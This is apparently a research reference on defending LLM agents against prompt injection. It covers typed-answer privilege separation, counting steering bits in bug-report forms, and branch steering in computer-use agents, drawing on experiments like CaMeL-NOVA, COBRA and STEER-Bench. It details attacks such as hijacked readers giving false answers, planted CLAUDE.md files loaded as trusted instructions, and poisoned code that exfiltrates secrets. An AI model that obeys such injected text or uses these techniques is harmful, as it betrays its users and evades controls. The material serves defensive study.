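Relative security doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every call, because without a plan there is no reference agent. Archestra's 2025 design appears to belong to this group, since its privileged agent chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. The theorems above therefore don't cover it, though it may still be secure. Having a plan doesn't make an agent safe, as the nine leaking examples show.

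Other guarantees don't require a fixed plan. An answer-set budget limits the number of transcripts for any agent, FIDES provides explicit secrecy, and the LLMbda theorems cover agents that write their code as they go. One could also try to define a reference agent for composed follow-ups, such as the same privileged model with a truthful reader, but a proof would have to cover every question the model might write after every possible answer.

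### Who decides what the agent releases or trusts

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, studied systems that release secrets and asked whether an attacker can affect what they release. In a system that is robust in their sense, an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) gives the example of a program that publishes u × s, where s is secret and u is untrusted. An attacker who sets u to 0 learns nothing, and one who sets it to 1 learns s, so the release isn't robust.

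The questions about deploy.py aren't robust either. Even if the agent always asked about the same line of the same file, an attacker who had hijacked the reader could choose which fact about the line to reveal. Follow-ups extend that choice to every file the agent might quote.

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden added a matching condition for trust, called transparent endorsement. A system may endorse a value only if its supplier could have read it. Otherwise, for example, a bidder in a sealed auction might get the system to accept a bid computed from a rival's secret bid. Nonmalleable information flow combines this condition with robust declassification, and they designed a small programming language that provably enforces it.

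For a coding agent, the supplier is the author of the issue. The agent may endorse an answer if the question contains only text that the author may read, but not if it quotes private code. The agent can still ask follow-ups, including ones selected by earlier answers, as long as every question leaves out private data. The rule prevents leaks like the one from deploy.py, but a false answer to a harmless question can still steer the agent.

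Garby and colleagues come closest to the problem of follow-ups in discussing chains of endorsements. They compare two programs. The first endorses one untrusted answer and, if it is yes, endorses a second. The other combines the two answers while both are still untrusted and endorses only the result. Both programs produce the same value with the same label, but in the first, the attacker's answer decides whether the second endorsement happens. To rule out such chains, Garby and colleagues built a version of endorse that marks everything it endorses and halts the program if it tries to endorse a marked value. Under the calculus's labelling rules, any answer used inside a branch that an endorsed answer selected also carries the mark. An agent restricted to this command therefore couldn't endorse one answer, use it to choose a follow-up, and then endorse the follow-up's answer.

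It could still use follow-ups as the second program does. In the earlier example with 16 files, a prewritten program could treat all five answers as untrusted and endorse only the final combination. The attacker could still choose among 32 outcomes, so this doesn't reduce the number of bits they can steer. However, everything that reaches the privileged agent would pass through a single check against a fixed list. A model could even write the follow-ups inside the quarantined conversation, and the privileged agent would still receive one of the same 32 results.

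## Experiments on a bug-fixing agent with typed answers

Jacob and colleagues tested whether an agent can fix bugs using only a reader's answers. A proof can't show this, although it can limit what an attacker does with those answers. They used the restricted answer types described earlier, a method they call type-directed privilege separation. Their bug-fixing agent gets almost all its information about a bug report from one fixed form. The design also includes a follow-up question, although they don't describe it as one.

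### A bug report as a form

The experiments started from mini-swe-agent, a coding agent that works through a command line. At each step the model writes a command and reads the output, until it has a patch (a set of proposed changes to the code). In the undefended version, the model has the bug report in its prompt from the start.

In the defended version, a reader studies the bug report and its own copy of the project, then fills in the form. It picks one of 52 bug categories, such as "off-by-one bug" or "race condition", and one of three sizes for the expected fix. Then it lists the relevant regions of code. Each region has a file number, a role, a first line and a last line. The file number is a position in a sorted list of the project's files, which software makes before the run and uses to turn the number back into a path. The eight roles include code that probably contains the bug,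 a test that probably covers it, and code that may call it.

The form goes to a planner, a model that hasn't seen the bug report. It explores a clean copy of the project and writes three plain-English plans for a fix. A judge, which has seen the bug report, then returns the number of the best plan. The privileged agent receives the form and the chosen plan, and writes the patch in another clean copy.

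### Results on 180 bug reports

The tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real GitHub issues with tests that check each fix. Jacob and colleagues removed feature requests, set aside 52 tasks for developing the form, and dropped three that crashed, which left 180. The model was GPT-5.2. They ended every bug report with a sentence asking for a new file called pipipi.py, and counted the attack as successful if the file appeared in the patch.

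The attack succeeded against the undefended agent in 98.9% of tasks and never against the defended one. But the defence reduced the share of tasks solved from 68.3% (123 tasks) to 45.0% (81 tasks). Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much older model, performs at roughly that level without a defence, solving 48.0% of SWE-bench Lite.

Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the form leaving out the explanations in real bug reports. For example, a user may report that a function should return an empty list instead of an error. The form has fields for the function and the type of bug, but none for what the function should do. The same method did not lower the success rate in their two simpler applications. The shopping agent succeeded in 22.4% of tasks with the defence and 21.8% without it, and a calendar agent succeeded in 91% with it and 90% without it.

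The 0% attack success rate is expected from the design, since the privileged agent never sees the sentence about pipipi.py and the form can't be used to request a new file by name. The test confirms that the software works as intended. It doesn't measure how far an attacker could get through dishonest answers on the form, because the injection wasn't written to produce them. The 45.0% comes from bug reports without an injection. If the added sentence had distracted the reader into returning useless forms, the agent would have fixed fewer bugs, but neither figure would have changed.

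Attacks found on GitHub suggest that dishonest answers should be tested separately. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 of these attacks against five models. Four resisted, while a small, fast model followed eight attacks, seven of them aimed at agents that sort issues. The most effective kind forged the agent's verdict and worked in four of eight cases. A forged verdict can be a valid answer from a fixed list, so a type check would let it through.

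### Bug reports that mislead

Jacob and colleagues leave misleading information out of their threat model, though they concede that an attacker could misdirect the privileged agent by getting the reader to fill the form with irrelevant details. Other researchers have tested misleading bug reports, but only on agents that read them directly.

*Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) tested 51 adversarial bug reports on a leading repair system, and 90% of them produced the kind of patch the attacker wanted. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, looked for patches that fix the reported bug but also add a security hole. In their most successful setting, 91% of the correct patches had one.

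The closest match to the form experiment is in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, where Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used mini-swe-agent. They rewrote each of 150 benchmark tasks in five ways, producing 750 reports meant to induce weaknesses such as unsafe command execution or weak hashing. Across three models, an average of 51.7% of the reports led to a patch that passed the project's tests and contained the weakness. In one example, they added a fake error trace and a requirement for a "resolver" hook to a real bug report. The agent fixed the bug and also wrote a helper that runs any command it finds in a certain environment variable.

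The form would probably stop that attack, because the attacker has to describe the hook and can't do so with categories and line numbers. An attacker limited to the form would have to find answers that lead an honest agent to write insecure code on its own. For example, a hijacked reader might classify a deliberately slow password-hashing function as a "performance bug" so that the agent replaces it with a faster, weaker one. Or it might point to a security check in the test suite and choose "flawed test". The planner and the privileged agent can both read the code and may see that nothing is wrong with it. Jacob and colleagues didn't measure how often such tricks work, so we can infer little about the form from the success rates for undefended agents.

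### About 109 bits in one round

The form gives a dishonest reader many possible answers to choose from. The calculation below is this reference's own, for an assumed project with 2,048 files of 1,024 lines each.

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bug category | 52 | 5.7 |
| Size of the fix | 3 | 1.6 |
| File, for each region | 2,048 | 11 |
| Role, for each region | 8 | 3 |
| First line, for each region | 1,024 | 10 |
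| Last line, for each region | 1,024 | 10 |

The first two fields carry 7.3 bits and each region carries 34, so a form with three regions carries about 109 bits. A hundred yes/no follow-ups carry 100 bits if software records any failure to answer as a no. One round of fixed questions can therefore allow more steering than a hundred adaptive rounds.

The reader also decides how many regions to list. Jacob and colleagues recommend a small upper limit on the length of lists, but don't give the limit for this form. With ten regions, the form would carry 347 bits. The line numbers need limits too, because a "whole number" with no maximum can be long enough to encode a message, just as a long list can.

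Simple checks don't reduce the total much. If software rejects regions that end before they begin and always sorts the regions in the same order, a form with three regions still carries about 104 bits. Replacing line numbers with function names helps more. With 50 functions per file, the project has 102,400 functions, so choosing one takes 16.6 bits, compared with 31 for a file and two line numbers. The whole form then carries about 66 bits. This saving doesn't require follow-ups, since the form is still fixed, but the privileged agent has to find the right lines within each function itself.

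Much of the 109 bits probably has little effect on the patch, since moving a region by one line will rarely matter, though the choice of file often will. The total is still large compared with what some designs allow. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents with limited permissions, including a bug-report reader that answers a single question, such as whether the report concerns a fault in the parser. The answer is yes, no or unclear, and software turns every failure or timeout into "unclear", so each call carries at most 1.6 bits and matching the form would take 69 calls. *L3M* acknowledges that the answer can still be false, and one three-way answer gives an agent far less information than the form about how to fix a bug.

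### The judge as a second round

The judge's choice among three plans is an adaptive follow-up, because the planner writes the plans after receiving the form. The judge has read the bug report, along with the reader's final reasoning and attempted fix. An attacker who wrote the report may therefore control the judge as well as the reader.

The judge compares the first two plans and then compares the winner with the third. These comparisons have four possible patterns of results, but software passes on only the number of the winning plan, which has three possible values. The second round therefore adds at most log2 3, or about 1.6 bits, raising the total for three regions from about 109 bits to 111.

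The options depend on the first round. Jacob and colleagues argue that the plans are safe because nothing the planner reads can contain an injected instruction. That seems right about instructions, but the attacker can still influence the plans by choosing the form. A form that points to the login code will produce three plans for changing the login code. Each possible form may lead to three different plans, so no one can list in advance all the options the judge might see. The number of possible transcripts stays small only because the judge must choose one of three options, whatever they are.

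A hijacked judge can also raise an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a dishonest form leads the planner to write a harmful plan 5% of the time, independently for each plan. If the agent used a single plan, the attacker would succeed at most 5% of the time. A hijacked judge can pick a harmful plan whenever at least one of the three is harmful, which happens 14% of the time. An honest judge would tend to reject plans that don't fit the bug report, although this may be difficult if the report itself is misleading.

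The extra round is worthwhile only if it helps the agent fix enough additional bugs. Jacob and colleagues compare the complete design only with the undefended agent, so their results don't separate the judge's contribution from the form's. Testing a version in which the privileged agent picks a plan without the judge would show how much the judge contributes. That version would also remove the 1.6 bits.

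### When an answer points to a file

Counting answers works only if the attacker can't reach the privileged agent in any other way. A file number is a short answer, but the agent then opens that file, which could contain text written by the attacker. In the experiment this was harmless, because the attacker wrote only the bug report and the project's files were clean.

With a pull request, the attacker also writes code. Suppose the attacker adds a file that contains instructions for coding agents, and the hijacked reader enters its number in the form. Software turns the number into a path, and the privileged agent opens the file. The file number counts as only 11 bits, but the agent has now read a page of the attacker's text, so the 11 bits no longer limit how much the attacker can steer it. A yes/no answer could have the same effect if a yes makes the agent open the changed file. The path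 is also a risk, because the attacker chooses the names of new files and a name can be long enough to contain an instruction. A list of file names from a pull request therefore isn't vetted.

Some agents load such files without any answer pointing to them. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that automatically review pull requests, using real GitHub workflows and products from four AI providers. Coding agents look for files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which hold a project's standing instructions. When an outsider added one in a pull request, the reviewing agent loaded it as trusted instructions before the review began, although no one had accepted the change. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack in the tested configurations. A typed form for the pull request's description would not have stopped the agent from loading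 the file.

Files can also do harm when the agent runs them. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted code in each of 20 real projects to send a secret to an outside server, then gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, different tasks. The secret got out in 8.6% of runs when Codex was asked to fix a bug and in 45.5% when it was asked to run the tests. The researchers suggest that an agent fixing a bug looks at files more selectively and so runs the poisoned ones less often. If that is right, a hijacked reader could raise the risk by listing a poisoned file as the test that covers the bug, which would give the agent a reason to run it.

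One defence is to build the list of files from the last approved version of the project, and to let the privileged agent open and run only that version. *Trident* (2026), which presents an agent for office and banking tasks, has a more general rule. A reader may choose an item from a list, but choosing an item doesn't make it trusted, and the planning model can't see its contents unless they come from a trusted source. Under this rule, an agent could handle a bug report about trusted code much as in the experiment. To work on the code in an outsider's pull request, it would have to ask further questions about that code instead of reading it.

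### One round compared with several

No coding experiment discussed here compares a fixed form with typed follow-ups on the same bug reports. The nearest comparison comes from Twin Agent, the July 2026 design by Hu and colleagues in which a reader gives the privileged agent free-text hints. The reader tries to include only the details from the bug report that the agent needs for its next step.

Twin Agent's success rate of 62.5% was slightly higher than the 61.2% for an undefended agent on the same bug reports. The form had lowered the success rate of Jacob and colleagues' agent by 23 percentage points. Both teams used GPT-5.2 and tasks from SWE-bench Lite, though not the same selection. The follow-ups alone may not explain the difference in results, because Twin Agent's messages not only arrive during the work but also consist of free text. A hint can include what a function should return,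 but the form can't convey this in any number of rounds unless someone adds a suitable question.

The copied-out hints described earlier led to a harmful change in 11 of 232 full runs (4.7%). But when Hu and colleagues checked only the privileged agent's next command, none of their 20 hints worked.

The difference could be chance, because an attack with a 4.7% success rate would fail 20 times in a row 38% of the time. But one of the failures shows how a longer run can be more dangerous. According to the hint, main.py did not load because a certain string was missing from its end. The agent looked for the file, checked how it ended, and searched the project for a rule that required the string, then added the string anyway. A test that stopped after the first command would have counted this run as safe.

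This is evidence that a false claim can take effect several steps later. It doesn't show that adaptive questioning helped the attacker, because the injection told the reader to copy out a prepared line as its first hint, whatever the agent had done. Because of the cost, Hu and colleagues decided against an attack that adjusts its hints over several turns. So the experiment doesn't show how much an attacker gains by watching the agent and reacting, although the design would let a hijacked reader do this.

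Jacob and colleagues' calendar agent does use typed answers over several rounds. It emails proposed meeting times to another person, a reader turns the reply into a list of time slots, and the agent either books one or proposes new times. Attacks got the undefended agent to reveal private event details in 63% of email threads, but they never worked on this version. The test searched the agent's emails for a marker phrase hidden in the event descriptions, so it would not have detected slower leaks. For example, someone who rejects every proposal learns a few more of the user's free hours from each new proposal.

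*Trident* applies an answer-set budget to this kind of questioning. Its planning model asks typed questions one at a time and can choose each one after seeing the last answer. A form with several questions counts the same against the budget as asking them separately. On a benchmark of 45 tasks that require reading untrusted text, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers, depending on the model, and another 5 to 10 for signals such as whether an action failed.

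That is far below the 109 bits of the bug form, but the tasks are different. An office agent can put an invoice amount or a drafted reply into a sealed variable and pass it on unread, which adds no bits. A coding agent has to reason about the location of a bug, so it needs to see the answer. The office agent also seems to suffer less from the lack of free text. In a sample of 48 failed runs, only one failed because the planning model needed text it wasn't allowed to see. More often, the planning model picked the wrong record, value or tool, or the reader gave a wrong answer.

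The budget did little to stop attacks in these tests. With GPT-4.1 and a simulated user who approves every request, 4.1% of attacks succeeded without a cap. By replaying the recorded runs, the researchers estimated that caps of 32 bits for answers and 32 bits for failure signals would lower this to 3.1%. They estimated that the caps would also reduce the share of tasks completed under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%. When the simulated user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on this benchmark succeeded, even without a cap.

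## Experiments on plans committed in advance and plans revised at each step

The experiments closest to the missing coding comparison use computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. An undefended agent looks at a new screenshot before every action, so a web page or an advertisement can influence each decision. Two overlapping research teams have built versions in which the planner never sees the screen and learns either nothing about it or only what a quarantined reader answers.

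A computer-use agent has the same basic structure as a coding agent, but the effect of a click depends on the page under the cursor, whereas a command to merge a pull request always does the same thing. Its planner also starts from a one-sentence task, with no information about what is on the screen. A coding agent's planner can usually read trusted parts of the project first, so it should need fewer branches for surprises, though none of these experiments measured how many it needs.

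### CaMeL-NOVA: a tree written before the first screenshot

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to computer use and named the result CaMeL-NOVA. The planner writes a complete branching program before any model looks at the screen. When the program runs, a reader first describes the current screen. A separate model call then compares the description with a condition from the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and returns a verdict. The verdict amounts to yes, no or unknown, so each one carries up to 1.6 bits. The planner never receives the verdict. Ordinary software uses it to pick a branch, and then the agent clicks or types.

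These plans are much larger than the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo, where the agent has named tools for tasks such as sending an email. The table gives averages per plan and includes results for a simpler computer-use prompt without the NOVA routine.

| | AgentDojo | Computer use, simple prompt | CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
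| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half of a CaMeL-NOVA plan consists of fallbacks that any given run skips. These fallbacks help the agent complete more tasks. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop programs, the agent with the simple prompt solved 11 within three attempts and CaMeL-NOVA solved 35. The fallbacks may not explain the whole gain, because the NOVA prompt also includes advice on finding buttons and navigating websites.

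They also give an attacker more ways to steer the run. If a run passed once through 24 yes/no branches that depend on the reader, a hijacked reader could choose among 2^24 paths, or about 17 million. This figure is rough because real runs skip many branches and repeat others in loops. The reader also returns the screen coordinates for each click. A 1,920 by 1,080 screen has about two million pixel positions, so each answer can carry up to 21 bits, although most positions on the same button have the same effect. A committed plan therefore doesn't by itself keep the number of possible transcripts small.

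### Fides-NOVA: a planner that sees only yes or no

Foerster and colleagues also built Fides-NOVA, which calls its planner again at every step. Repeated calls alone don't make the agent adaptive. The version of FIDES they started from hides even the yes/no verdicts from the planner, so the planner can't react to anything and in effect writes a plan without branches.

Fides-NOVA lets the planner see yes/no values but hides screen descriptions, page text and coordinates. This allows it to compose follow-ups during the exchange, because a yes or no can affect which question the planner writes next.

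The change could also let the planner reconstruct a hidden text by asking a series of yes/no questions about it. To limit this, Foerster and colleagues cap a run at 15 screen actions and 70 function calls, and let the agent use each stored result at most five times. Five yes/no questions about one stored description reveal at most 5 bits. But the agent can have the reader describe the same screen again, which creates a new stored result with five more uses, so the cap of 70 calls matters more. If every call returned a yes or no, the planner would receive up to 70 bits.

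| | CaMeL-NOVA | Fides-NOVA |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at the first attempt | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| Tasks solved within five attempts | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Tokens, compared with an undefended agent | 1.88 times | 29.6 times |
| Model charges for a separate set of 17 tasks | $5.40 | $76.07 |

Both systems ran the same 60 tasks. Their success rates differ by five tasks with one attempt and by one task with five attempts, and either gap could be due to chance. The difference in token use is much clearer. Fides-NOVA sends the whole history to the planner at every step, while CaMeL-NOVA calls the planner once per attempt.

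The absolute success rates are inflated because the screen-reading model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, had already solved all 60 tasks without a defence. CaMeL-NOVA solved 15.0% of all 339 tasks that OSWorld can check automatically on the first attempt. The five-attempt figures also apply only if someone can tell which attempt worked, and each new attempt gives an attacker another chance.

In this comparison, revising the plan at each step brought no clear gain in usefulness when the planner could see only yes/no answers. Foerster and colleagues report attacks only on CaMeL-NOVA, so the comparison doesn't show which agent an attacker can steer more.

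### Branch steering

A planted instruction can't add a step to a committed plan, but an attacker can try to make the agent take a harmful path among the many the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues named this branch steering. The attacker changes what appears on the screen so that the quarantined model reports something false, which leads the agent to a bad result while it follows its own plan. For example, an agent that plans to close cookie notices may click on an advertisement that looks like one and end up on the attacker's website.

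One check on the reader's answers compares them with the page's underlying structure, and another has a second model look at the screenshot. In tests against ten attacks each, the first check caught 6 and the second caught 5. The first also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the second on 3, mostly by mistaking real cookie notices for fake ones. Stricter checks would catch more attacks but stop more legitimate work.

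How hard an attack is depends on what the plan already contains. According to Foerster and colleagues, nearly every browsing plan includes routine steps where one false answer can be enough to send the agent to another website or make the task fail. A fraudulent payment is harder to cause because the user's task must already involve a payment, at least two false answers must fit together, and the agent must be logged in at the right moment. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan with both a reading step and a sending step, and must corrupt both.

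This ranking seems plausible, but they didn't measure how quickly success falls as an attack requires more false answers. The ranking may also fit coding agents less well. On a screen, each deception can take separate work. But once one malicious issue has hijacked the quarantined model, that model follows the attacker's instructions in all its answers, so a second false answer may be almost as easy to get as the first.

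### What the attacker knows about the plan

Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's task and the agent's tools, and can roughly predict the plan. They present this as a worst case, but argue that it is realistic because a website supports a limited number of tasks and planners tend to solve similar problems in similar ways.

Their measurements only partly support the second reason. The planner wrote several plans for the same task, and these used tools in similar proportions, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical. But two plans for the same task shared only about 4% of their complete paths. An attacker can therefore probably predict that a plan will look for a cookie notice, but not the exact series of answers that leads to a particular click.

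Even a hijacked reader that sees every question can't tell from the questions what the agent will do after each answer. If only one of 32 transcripts leads to the harmful action, random answers reach it about 3% of the time. An attacker who can run the same planner on similar tasks can do better by looking for answers that lead to the harmful action in most of the sample plans. Many public software projects publish their coding agents' standing instructions, which would make this easier.

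Keeping the plan secret may help a little, but a designer shouldn't rely on it.

### STEER-Bench: two agents with nearly the same failure rate

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured how often branch steering works. Four of the five researchers had also worked on CaMeL-NOVA. Their benchmark, STEER-Bench, has 101 tasks in nine areas, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to medical doses. Some tasks have several attacks, for a total of 199 attack cases. An attack counts as successful if the test environment records the harmful outcome defined for that task.

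General computer-use agents can attempt 74 of the 199 cases. The other 125 need features these agents lack, such as calls to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). On those 74 cases, attacks succeeded 67 times (90.5%) against a step-by-step agent and 65 times (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA.

This is good evidence that committing to a plan doesn't stop branch steering. It is only weak evidence about adaptivity, because the two agents also differ in other ways. The step-by-step agent used only UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model that read the screen directly and chose each action. CaMeL-NOVA used GPT-5 as its planner and the small model as its reader. The better planner might have made CaMeL-NOVA safer, or its longer plans might have given attackers more options. The researchers also ran each case only once per agent, so a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

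In one group of cases, planted text that tried to introduce an action outside the plan succeeded 89% of the time against both agents, although CaMeL-NOVA is supposed to make such actions impossible. Zingrillo and colleagues don't explain the figure, but it may be this high because the benchmark judges attacks by their outcomes. If the plan includes a click on whatever the reader finds, that click can have an unintended effect even when the agent follows the plan exactly. A coding agent would have the same problem with a planned step such as "run the test that the reader names".

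### COBRA: limits on what each branch may do

Zingrillo and colleagues accept that an attacker may choose the branch, and try to limit the damage a wrong branch can do. In their system, COBRA, the planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. Ordinary code extracts the branches. For each branch, a second call to the planner then limits which sites the agent may contact, which tools it may call and which values it may pass to them. If the request leaves out something important for security, such as a delivery address, and no trusted source can supply it, COBRA asks the user. COBRA completes all these steps before the reader looks at anything.

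During the run, software combines the limits from nested branches and removes a branch's permissions once the agent leaves it. Proxy programs between the agent and the outside world check every web request and MCP call against the current limits. If a branch permits a payment of $40, the proxy blocks a request to pay $80. COBRA therefore reduces the number of reachable actions, but not the number of transcripts an attacker can choose from.

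None of the 199 attacks succeeded against the complete system, but 174 succeeded when Zingrillo and colleagues turned off the protection that each group of cases was designed to test. COBRA kept 97% of benign utility. It wrongly blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 runs without an attack, all in the groups that test changes between branches or deep nesting.

The zero calls for some caution because the same team designed the benchmark and the defence, and because a language model writes the limits. The researchers compared the limits with their own annotations in 30 cases and found 28 correct, one too strict, and one that allowed an operation the user hadn't authorised.

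Some attacks also failed because the agent stopped to ask a question. In 22 cases the user's request left out a necessary value, and COBRA asked for it in 20 of them, which ended the run. In a follow-up test on 11 such tasks, a simulated user supplied the missing value. Without an attack, the agent then completed 10 of the 11 tasks, and no attack succeeded. When the user instead told the agent to use the value on file, it completed none of the tasks.

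COBRA has several other limits:

- Without an approved description of a website's operations, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. On WASP, a benchmark of planted instructions on web pages, this stopped all 5 attacks that used another site and none of the 14 that misused the same site. With descriptions, it stopped all 19.
- It can't judge free text. Two more WASP attacks used a permitted request and differed only in what the text said.
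- It doesn't check email sent outside the web or direct changes to files.
- It doesn't check whether an answer that selects a branch is true, or limit how often the agent repeats a permitted request.

The gap for direct file changes matters most for coding. A coding version might let the "documentation" branch edit only the documentation folder, and the "bug in login.py" branch edit only that file and its tests. The file-editing tool could enforce these limits. Command-line access would be harder to restrict, because a single command can run a program that does almost anything. Even with good limits, a hijacked reader could get the agent to make a bad change to login.py.

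Agents that commit to a plan also solve fewer tasks when the same model fills every role. On 361 desktop tasks with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 51.0% as a step-by-step agent and 38.8% as both planner and reader in COBRA. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 42.1% and 25.5%. The step-by-step agent also sees the screen directly, so the gaps combine the effects of committing early and hiding the screen.

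Adding branches to a plan can recover part of the loss. Zingrillo and colleagues had GPT-5 write five plans for each task and merge them into one, with UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the reader. The merged plans solved 105 tasks at the first attempt, compared with 78 for single plans. They also give an attacker more paths to steer the agent into, so the limits on each branch matter more.

### Why the existing comparisons don't settle the question

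No published experiment seems to give an agent false answers and vary only the number of questions or whether they depend on earlier answers. A few studies appear to do this, but they also change other things.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared planners built on the same information-flow rules in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. Their agent, Prudentia, knows the rules and tries to plan around them. With GPT-5, it completed 72.7% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, against 57.1% for FIDES. They ran these tests under benign conditions. The rules stop any disallowed call, and they assume the user rejects malicious ones, so no attack can succeed. The study therefore measures how often an agent has to interrupt its user and doesn't test how far false answers can steer it.

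Prudentia shows how trying to interrupt the user less often can widen the channel. If an email lists ten jobs, the agent can ask the user to approve the whole email once instead of approving ten actions. The planner then reads the email as trusted text. If the user misses a planted instruction, the budget for short answers no longer limits it.

*Trident* comes closer because it compares its own adaptive questioning with CaMeL's committed plans. With GPT-4.1, no attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while 4.1% succeeded against the adaptive agent. However, CaMeL completed 9.8% of attacked runs, and the adaptive agent completed 54.2%. One possible reading is that revising the plan makes an agent more useful but also easier to attack.

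But most of CaMeL's failures had other causes. Of its 1,215 runs, 574 failed because a policy denied a harmless call that depended on untrusted data, and another 377 failed because the reader couldn't extract the information the plan needed. An agent that stops this often also gives attacks little chance to work. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of committing to a plan with the effects of strict policies and a different reader interface.

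*Trident* reports 175 successful attacks across four models when the user approved everything, 148 of them on tasks where the untrusted content determines which actions to take. In those tasks, the attacker's request looks like one more item on the user's list. This suggests that the range of permitted actions deserves at least as much attention as the number of questions, although the paper doesn't vary the two separately.

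### An experiment that would isolate adaptivity

A controlled test on a coding agent wouldn't need injections at all, because software could supply the false answers directly. The researchers would take a set of real bug reports, one privileged model and one set of tools, and allow five yes/no questions per report under three conditions:

1. The model writes all five questions in advance.
2. The model writes a full question tree in advance, with up to 31 questions.
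3. The model writes each question after seeing the previous answer.

In every condition, the same model would then write a patch from the questions and answers. Five yes/no answers allow only 32 possible transcripts, so the researchers could run all 32 for every report and check each patch for harm. With 300 reports, this takes 28,800 runs across all conditions. The share of reports with at least one harmful transcript is the success rate of an attacker who knows exactly how the agent will respond. The average over all 32 is the rate for an attacker who answers at random. The researchers could also use answers from a truthful reader to measure how many bugs the agent fixes under each condition.

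All three conditions allow the same number of transcripts, so any difference in harm would come from what the model asks and how it uses the answers. If the second and third conditions gave similar results, composing questions during the exchange would add little risk compared with using a question tree written in advance. If the third led to more harm, the researchers could look for the questions that caused the increase. A fourth condition could also fix the actions in advance.

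Five bits are probably too few to fix most bugs. A more realistic experiment would give each condition a larger budget, perhaps 20 bits, and search for harmful transcripts instead of running all of the roughly one million possible ones. It should also compare the conditions at equal usefulness, because comparing them at equal numbers of questions could hide the main advantage of adaptivity.

The same setup could test how much coordination an attack needs. Software would replace one, two or three of a truthful reader's answers with false ones. The truthful reader would have to stay available during the run, because a false early answer changes the later questions.

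Detecting small differences would require many bug reports. A study needs about 680 reports per condition to reliably distinguish a 10% attack rate from a 15% rate if each condition uses different reports. Using the same reports in every condition would reduce this number, as long as the researchers account for the pairing.

An easier first step would be to run Fides-NOVA on the 74 STEER-Bench cases, since the result for CaMeL-NOVA already exists. Both agents could use the same planner and reader. But attacks already succeed 88% of the time against CaMeL-NOVA, so Fides-NOVA could not do much worse. The test would be more informative if the attacker could corrupt only one answer per run.
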